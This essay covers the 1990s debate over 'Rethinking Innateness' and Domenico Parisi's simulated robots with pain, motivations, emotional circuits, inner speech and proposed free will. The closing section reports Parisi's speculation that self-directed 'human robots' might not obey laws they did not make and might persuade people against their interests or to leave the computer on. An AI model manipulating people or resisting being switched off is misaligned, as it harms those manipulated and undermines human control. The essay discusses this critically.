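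The authors admitted another weakness in their last chapter. Most of the networks learned from fixed examples, whereas a baby has goals and chooses what to attend to. They thought that basic goals come from evolution, not learning, and suggested studying them with artificial life and evolutionary models. Parisi's group was already building such models, though the chapter does not mention the Rome simulations. In the book's terms, the Rome creatures had innate representations, since each inherited all of its weights. This does not contradict the argument about the cortex, because genes can easily specify a few dozen connections. But it means that the case against innate knowledge is based mainly on brain research and networks that learn, and very little on the networks that evolved in Rome.

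### Does a sudden change need a new mechanism?

The book also challenged the habit of explaining each stage in a child's development by a new ability. One of its simplest models is the equation

dy/dt = by + c

where y is a measure of performance, such as the number of words a child uses, and b and c are constants. Suppose b is 0.1 a month and c is one word a month. A child with 10 words gains two words a month, and a child with 200 gains 21. Vocabulary takes off, yet nothing in the process has changed. Matthew Rispoli, whose review opened the journal's discussion, thought the chapter on such models the best in the book, because researchers could no longer assume that a stage was real without ruling out continuous growth.

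Virginia Valian (1999) disagreed in *Rethinking learning*, arguing that y measures behaviour, so the equation can't describe what a child knows. She also objected that b and c are merely the numbers needed to produce the curve, and that calling one of them "ability to learn" does not explain that ability. Plunkett, Elman and Bates replied that the book's networks, unlike the equations, contain internal representations. They also denied claiming that new mechanisms never appear. They answered her first objection only by turning to a different kind of model, and did not answer the second.

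They also argued about data on people who had learned English as a second language. Up to a certain starting age, scores on a grammar test fall steadily as the age rises. Beyond it, they vary widely and show no clear trend. Earlier researchers had fitted a separate straight line to each part, which suggests that a sensitive period ends. *Rethinking Innateness* fitted one smooth curve to all the data and reported that it explained more of the variation than the two lines did on average. Valian replied that the proper test is to add up the squared distance of every point from its own line. Plunkett, Elman and Bates took her to be adding together the percentages of variation that the two lines explained, which can give a total above 100%, and called her method impossible. She had not recommended that method, so her objection went unanswered. A fair comparison would also have to allow for two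 lines having more adjustable numbers than one curve, which makes them easier to fit.

Rispoli's own criticism was that the researchers had simplified the language too much. In one of Elman's simulations, every word was either a noun or a verb, whereas English has words like *smell* that can be both. In the simulations of past-tense learning, the networks received only the basic and past forms of each verb, which someone had already picked out. Plunkett, Elman and Bates said that a model, like an experiment, leaves out whatever does not bear on the hypothesis. They also said that a network could handle *smell* because it would respond to the word's position in the sentence. Nick Chater and Martin Redington offered some support from real speech. They and a colleague had grouped words by the two words on either side of them, and the groups closely matched the usual parts of speech. But they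 had not shown how a learner sorts out words with two uses, and they noted that networks like Elman's did much worse as the vocabulary grew.

Others objected to the choice of models. Hahn (1999), in *Language acquisition also needs non-connectionist models*, argued that researchers could not tell which results depended on neural networks without comparing those networks with other kinds of program. Shultz and Mareschal (1997), in *Rethinking innateness, learning, and constructivism*, complained that the book avoided constructivism, Jean Piaget's idea that children build new mental structures as they develop. Their earlier paper, *Generative connectionist networks and constructivist cognitive development* (1996), described networks that build their own architecture while they learn. Because this architecture is partly a result of learning, it does not fit neatly among the innate constraints.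 The six authors' 1998 chapter leaves some room for this by including growing networks under timing, but their growth follows a schedule instead of being part of learning.

### Do brains settle the question?

In December 1998 the journal *Mind & Language* published four responses to the book and a reply, *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is ‘Innate’?*, by Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett, Johnson, Elman and Bates. Parisi was not a co-author of the reply.

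The most serious challenge concerned the use of brain research. Samuels (1998), in *What brains won't tell us about the mind*, argued that this evidence might have no bearing on whether representations are innate. Moving a piece of cortex shows that the tissue has no fixed content, but the whole organism could still develop the same knowledge in every normal environment, and a nativist could mean no more than that by "innate". Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues called this idea too vague to be scientifically useful because it doesn't describe how genes lead to the knowledge. They were right to ask for a mechanism, but the lack of one doesn't show that the knowledge is learned. Samuels's point means that the argument works only against nativists who make claims about wiring.

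Clark, whose review was largely favourable, proposed that architecture and representations lie on a continuum. He added that an architecture might count as specific to language if evolution had favoured it for that purpose. The five replied that having the tools to discover something is different from knowing it in advance. They conceded one borderline case, in which a network starts with random weights but its structure drives it to the same final weights whatever it experiences. They said nobody had found a part of the cortex that develops this way.

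Harris questioned a simulation of vocabulary growth in which the network was trained on all its words from the start, while children learn a few at a time. The five predicted that a gradual version would resemble children even more closely, but had not run it. The linguist David Lightfoot was the most hostile critic. In *Promises, Promises* (1998), he called the book the product of an uncomfortable collaboration and found it surprisingly dismissive of the poverty of the stimulus. He also claimed that its model of the past tense contained mechanisms specific to language. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues answered that the same network could have learned to balance a beam, and that only its training had specialised it for verbs.

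### The dispute today

According to Dupre, whose entry draws on work as recent as 2025, nobody now defends a blank slate. Empiricists such as Michael Tomasello accept innate abilities to recognise patterns, share attention and understand other people, but deny that any innate system exists only for language. Most nativists now describe the innate contribution as a constraint on how a language system develops, rather than as a body of knowledge. Marcus reads even Chomsky's "language acquisition device" as a specialised mechanism for learning.

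This version of nativism is much harder to refute with the evidence in *Rethinking Innateness*. A learning mechanism dedicated to language could be a form of innate architecture, which the six accepted in principle, and the experiments on rewired cortex do not rule out such a mechanism. On other points, the discussion has moved closer to their view. They rejected arguments for innate grammar based on the location of language in the brain, universals and critical periods, and Dupre calls all these arguments suggestive but inconclusive.

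Dupre's case rests on the poverty of the stimulus, which *Rethinking Innateness* treated briefly. The book concentrated on a theorem by E. M. Gold, who proved that a learner cannot identify certain kinds of grammar from correct sentences alone. It replied that Gold's learner tests whole grammars one at a time, which no child does. But Chomsky's example of English questions does not depend on Gold's theorem.

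Dupre also devotes a supplement to language models. These models learn fluent grammar by predicting the next word, the task Elman gave his small network, and they no longer have the difficulty with large vocabularies that Chater and Redington reported. They show that general learning can go much further than many nativists expected. But most train on far more text than a child could hear, and the fourth step of Chomsky's argument concerns what a child could learn from the speech around it.

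## Robots with bodies, emotions and wishes of their own

Most of the networks in *Rethinking Innateness* had no goals, and Parisi spent much of his later career addressing that gap. He and his colleagues in Rome simulated robots that looked for food when they were hungry, rested when they were in pain and ran from predators. He argued that some of these robots had emotions. He also planned robots that would think, talk to themselves and do what they wanted.

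### Robots as theories

Parisi wanted psychologists to state their theories as robots. In *Robots with language* (2010), he wrote that explaining a behaviour means constructing a robot that reproduces it. He had already argued for computer simulation in an Italian book, *Simulazioni* (2001), and he extended the argument to the whole of human life in *Future Robots* (2014). Its chapters cover motivation, language and mental life, then robot families, property, politics, economies and religion.

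Parisi's main complaint was still that psychologists' theories are too vague, as he had told l'Unità in 1988. In *The other half of the embodied mind* (2011), he blamed this on words, which often mean different things to different people. When a theory is built as a robot, physical or simulated, the robot's behaviour is the theory's prediction, and researchers can compare it with experimental results or data on the brain.

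A word like "category" is then acceptable only if someone can point to what it refers to in a robot. In *Human, Not Humanoid, Robots*, Parisi (2016) gave the example of robots that eat roundish objects and avoid angular ones, which are poisonous. No two objects have the same shape, but the robots treat all the roundish ones alike, so they have a category of food. The category is also visible in the hidden units of their networks, as the category of edible mushrooms was in the 1998 simulation. Parisi treated the word "emotion" the same way, and much of the argument about his robots is about whether he was right to.

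Parisi distinguished "human" robots from humanoid ones. A humanoid robot is a product that looks somewhat like a person, can walk or grasp things, and succeeds if people buy it. He meant a human robot to be a theory, which would succeed only if the robot did everything that people do. It would need a heart, lungs and hormones as well as a brain, and it would grow up, make friends, fall ill and die. No such robot exists, and in the preface to *Future Robots* he wrote that his own robots reproduced some very limited aspects of human life in a very simplified form.

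Like the earlier language programs, a robot could succeed without working the way people do. Parisi preferred one robot that reproduces many phenomena crudely to a separate, realistic robot for each. This was a partial safeguard, because a mechanism that has to reproduce many phenomena is less likely to fit the facts by luck. Researchers can also keep adding detail to a simulation until it matches reality, but a complete copy of a person would be about as hard to understand as the person. Parisi did not know when they should stop adding detail, and left the question to philosophers of science.

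### What lies inside the body

Parisi set out the idea of "internal robotics" in a 2004 article of that title. It means building robots whose control system interacts with the inside of their bodies as well as with the outside world. Most robots sense and act on only the objects around them. An animal's brain also receives signals from inside the body, such as hunger and pain, and acts on the heart, the gut and the hormones.

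In *The Evolution of Pain*, Acerbi and Parisi (2007) described a difference between the environments outside and inside the body. Food has its properties whether or not an organism senses them, so evolution only has to find a good response. Inside the body, evolution also has to produce the signal, because an injury does not hurt unless the body has evolved a way to signal it to the brain. People who cannot feel pain often die young, some from accidents and more from irreversible damage to joints that they did not move often enough.

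One of the group's examples of an internal signal was a biological clock. Some of their simulated creatures looked for food in the light and stopped moving in the dark. This usually worked well, but a creature that walked into a dark cave would stop there permanently. Creatures that evolved an internal clock could tell day from night without using their eyes.

Acerbi and Parisi's own example was pain. Their 100 creatures look for food in a square that always contains five pieces. Two inputs to each creature's network give the distance and angle of the nearest piece, and a third is 1 when the body is damaged and 0 otherwise. Two outputs control turning and speed. A creature gains one point for each piece it eats and loses two for each step it moves while in pain. Each injury lasts 20 steps. Acerbi and Parisi put the chance of injury at 0.01% per step, but this looks like a mistake for 1%,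 since the creatures were in pain about 15% of the time.

After 1,000 generations, the creatures stopped in 90% of the steps in which they felt pain but in only about 15% of all steps. The connection from the pain input to speed had become strongly negative, while the connection to turning stayed around zero because turning on the spot carried no penalty.

In a second simulation, each creature also inherited a gene with a value between 0 and 1, which set how much random noise obscured the pain signal. The first generation had values of at least 0.9, so the signal was almost useless. After about 200 generations the average was below 0.1, and by the end the creatures did about as well as those in the first simulation.

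This result is more modest than the evolution of pain itself, because Acerbi and Parisi had already connected damage to the pain input and evolution only had to remove the noise. Resting did not speed up healing in the simulation, and it was an advantage only because they had set a penalty for moving. Parisi later argued that robots would let scientists study people with the detachment they bring to nature. But someone still has to choose rewards and penalties, like the one for moving, and the choice can reintroduce the assumptions he hoped to remove.

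Hunger and thirst raise a further problem because a robot can't go to food and water at the same time. In 1992, Cecconi and Parisi published work on networks with "motivational units". In Parisi's later description, these robots carry stores of energy and water, and a low store activates sensors for hunger or thirst. After some generations, hungry robots look for food and ignore water, and thirsty ones do the reverse. In his lecture slides *Mental Robotics*, Parisi treated this as a form of attention in which hunger blocks the input from water and thirst blocks the input from food.

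The strength of a motivation can also depend on how scarce its object is. In a simulation that Parisi published with Federico Da Rold and Giancarlo Petrosino in 2011, male robots could mate again at once, while females had an infertile period after mating. When the researchers then gave individual robots a choice, most males preferred a fertile female to food, which was always available, but preferred food to an infertile female. Fertile females tended to choose food over a male, and Parisi suggested that they could wait to mate because males were always looking for them.

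### A robot that runs from a predator

Parisi divided the behaviour of any creature with several motivations into two levels. At the strategic level it "decides" which motivation to pursue, and at the tactical level it carries out the behaviour. A robot may be excellent at finding food and still die because it looks for food when it needs water. Parisi used "decides" to mean only a physical process in which the strongest motivation determines what the robot does. The strength of each motivation depends on the robot's needs and on what it currently senses.

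In Parisi's view, emotions improve a robot's decisions about what to do by changing the strengths of its motivations. Suppose a robot's motivation to eat has a strength of 0.6 and its motivation to escape from an approaching predator has a strength of 0.5. The robot will go on eating. But if the sight of the predator produces an emotional state that adds 0.3 to the motivation to escape, the robot will run.

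Parisi and Petrosino published an experiment on this idea in 2010, and Parisi summarised it in *The other half of the embodied mind*. The robots are simulated versions of the Khepera, a small round robot with two wheels. They can perceive only what is in front of them, up to a certain distance. They have to eat to stay alive, but from time to time a predator appears, and contact with it is fatal.

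One population has an ordinary network, with inputs for food and the predator, a hidden layer and outputs that control movement. The other has the same network plus an emotional circuit, a group of extra units that receive activation from the predator inputs and send it to the hidden units or the outputs. An emotional unit has a threshold and can stay active after its input ends. A genetic algorithm sets the threshold, the persistence and the connection weights.

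The persistence is useful because a robot that turns to flee no longer sees the predator. Suppose an emotional unit keeps 80% of its activation from one cycle to the next. If it starts at 1 when the predator appears, it will still be at about 0.5 three cycles after the predator goes out of sight, and will still push the robot to run. The ordinary network has no such persistence. Once the predator is out of view, the network receives the same inputs as if there had never been a predator, so food ahead can attract the robot again.

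The robots with the emotional circuit lived longer. They stopped looking for food as soon as the predator appeared. Parisi added in 2016 that they kept running after losing sight of it. Robots without the circuit were slower to switch from eating to escaping, and the predator killed more of them. He reported similar benefits when robots had to choose between eating and drinking, looking for a mate, caring for offspring or resting after an injury. In the mating simulation, robots with the circuit ignored food as soon as they saw a robot of the opposite sex, and they had more offspring.

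### Are these emotions?

Parisi argued that the robots really have emotions. The emotional circuit in the predator robots changes their behaviour in a way that helps them survive, and in 2016 he wrote that these robots could therefore be said to experience fear. He thought that some humanoid robots, which smile or frown to appeal to people, display emotions they do not have, because the expressions play no role in deciding what they do.

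If an emotion is just a state that improves the choice between motivations, Parisi was right that robots can have emotions. But people who ask whether a robot is afraid usually want to know whether it feels anything, and the usefulness of a state does not show that the robot feels it. A phone that postpones updates when its battery is low also manages competing tasks better, but few people would think it feels anxious.

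Acerbi and Parisi had raised this problem in 2007. They called it a complex question that they could not really address, but suggested that the felt quality of pain might guarantee priority to one of the many signals that reach the brain at once. That would give feeling a function, but it doesn't explain why giving a signal priority should feel like anything. Their own creatures gave pain priority through one large negative weight, which doesn't seem to require feeling.

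It is also unclear how much emotion contributed to the robots' longer lives. The emotional circuit gives a network more units, a form of memory and an additional path from the predator inputs to the wheels. Memory alone might keep a robot fleeing, and the additional path might explain why it reacted faster when it first saw a predator. To separate these effects, researchers would need at least two more populations, one with the same number of ordinary extra units and one with a general memory that stores food and predators alike. In 2011 Parisi accepted that the results still needed comparison with those of alternative models. He could have replied that persistence is part of fear, since people stay frightened after a danger has passed, but that reply again depends on how he defined emotion.

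A further difficulty is that, by Parisi's own description, his robots had only part of what an emotion requires. He followed William James and Carl Lange in holding that a felt emotion comes largely from changes in the body, such as a racing heart, and their effects on the brain. Yet he acknowledged in *The other half of the embodied mind* that the emotional circuit did not interact with the rest of the robot's body. Some of his other robots had sensors for hunger, thirst or pain, so their bodies could influence the circuit, but the circuit had no heart or hormones to act on. In 2016 Parisi included this two-way interaction with the organs in his description of robots that feel emotions. On the next page he said that the predator robots experienced fear, although their emotional units sent signals only to the motor units.

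Other researchers have since given the body a larger role. For a 2013 doctoral thesis, O'Bryne built predator and prey robots from LEGO instead of simulating them. Their performance depended on their bodies and surroundings as well as their control systems, and closer integration with the body improved it. In *Hedonic quality or reward?* (2016), Lewis and Cañamero studied a robot that had physiological needs and had to survive in its environment. They found that pleasure, as they modelled it, improved the robot's viability and made its behaviour more flexible, even when the pleasure was unrelated to satisfying a need. These results support Parisi's view that emotion-like states are useful, and O'Bryne's also support his view that robots need bodies. They are not evidence for or against robots having feelings.

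### Mental life

The predator robots become "afraid" only when they see a predator, but a thought can also frighten a person. In his slides, Parisi defined mental life as having internal representations of sensory input when the input is absent. An internal representation is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When a robot sees a tree, the tree causes such a pattern. If the network produces a similar pattern by itself, the robot has a mental image of a tree. The pattern is a recollection if it corresponds to something the robot sensed in the past, and a prediction if it matches what the robot will sense next.

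A network with mental life therefore needs some units that both produce the pattern and block outside input. In sleep there is almost no input to block, and the result is a dream. To be aware, the network must keep re-creating the same pattern while blocking new input that would replace it. This lets the robot keep using a representation of an object after the object has disappeared.

Parisi also asked what each ability is good for. A robot might find an invisible target by the position of two landmarks. If an obstacle hides one of them, the robot can't find the target unless it can predict what it would have seen. Another robot might throw stones at prey. It can use the weight of the stone, the distance and the force it plans to use to predict whether the stone will hit, and refrain from throwing if it won't.

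Parisi gave language a large part in mental life. In *Robots with language*, he described a network with one part for objects and actions and another for speech sounds. The robot learns connections between the two parts by experiencing words together with things. Afterwards, seeing an object can activate its name, and hearing the name can activate the representation of the object, even when the robot is talking only to itself. When robots heard one word with edible mushrooms and another with poisonous ones, their internal patterns for the two kinds also became more distinct and they made fewer mistakes. In 2011 Parisi added that a word has emotional meaning if the activity it starts spreads to the emotional circuit.

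Roboticists still study inner speech and emotion. Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026) connect the two in a robot in *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, but their paper is not about the bodily needs that Parisi put at the centre of emotion.

Parisi thought "What is consciousness?" was the wrong question. He argued in his slides that the question leads people to imagine consciousness as a single thing with clear boundaries, no degrees and no changes over time, because it has a single word. He preferred to study images, recollections, plans, dreams and awareness separately, and to build robots that have them.

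This is sensible advice for research, since it is much easier to test whether a robot can predict than whether it is conscious. But a researcher could reproduce everything on Parisi's list and still not know whether the robot feels anything. Parisi still used the word "conscious" later in the same slides. He called a representation conscious if it activates the sounds that go with it, so that language makes representations conscious. By that standard, neither the fear of the predator robots nor the pain of a newborn baby is conscious, because neither the robots nor the baby has language.

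### Free will, and living with human robots

Parisi concluded that human robots must do what they want to do, because people do. A humanoid robot may work out how to move its arm towards a cup, but a person has decided that it should pick up the cup. A human robot would also have to choose the goal. Parisi, in *Robots That Have Free Will*, the abstract of a talk for a 2016 conference at Aarhus University, set four conditions for free will:

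1. The robot can predict the consequences of an action before it acts.
2. It judges them as good or bad by standards that come from evolution and learning, including learning from others.
3. It carries out the action only if it judges the consequences to be good.
4. It has a human-like language, in which it talks to others and to itself and reasons about the consequences.

In the design he described for the first three, one group of units receives the current input and a planned movement and predicts the result. A second group classifies the predicted result as good or bad, and the robot moves only if it is good. A chess program that has learned by playing against itself already meets these conditions in a limited way, so most of the difference between it and a person has to come from language and a wider range of motivations.

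Parisi's conditions also leave out whether the agent could have acted otherwise, which many philosophers regard as the central issue. A network without random elements will always make the same choice in the same state. Parisi regarded human beings as part of nature too, so on his view this would be no more of an obstacle to free will for a robot than for a person. Someone who thinks free will requires more than causes and effects will reject his account for both robots and people.

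Parisi saw that robots with their own wishes would conflict with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require robots to protect and obey people. He wrote that human robots could not obey laws unless they had made the laws themselves. He expected human robots to create more serious problems than humanoid robots, even if they existed only in computers. Many people might prefer a simulated society to the real one. The robots might persuade people to act against their own interests or to leave the computer on. A robot copy of a friend would also raise the question of which one was the friend.

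Parisi thought that laws could prohibit dangerous technologies but doubted that anyone could limit science. That contrast is too sharp, because many countries already restrict research on human subjects and embryos. His distinction also suggests a precaution. If simulations of human robots are enough for scientific purposes, researchers could study them without giving the public access. This would reduce the risk of manipulation, though not the risk to the researchers.

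It would do nothing about what Parisi called the true danger, that people would come to know themselves as scientists know nature. In the Aarhus abstract, he predicted that humanity would one day have to choose between living with the problems such robots bring and giving up the attempt to understand itself scientifically.
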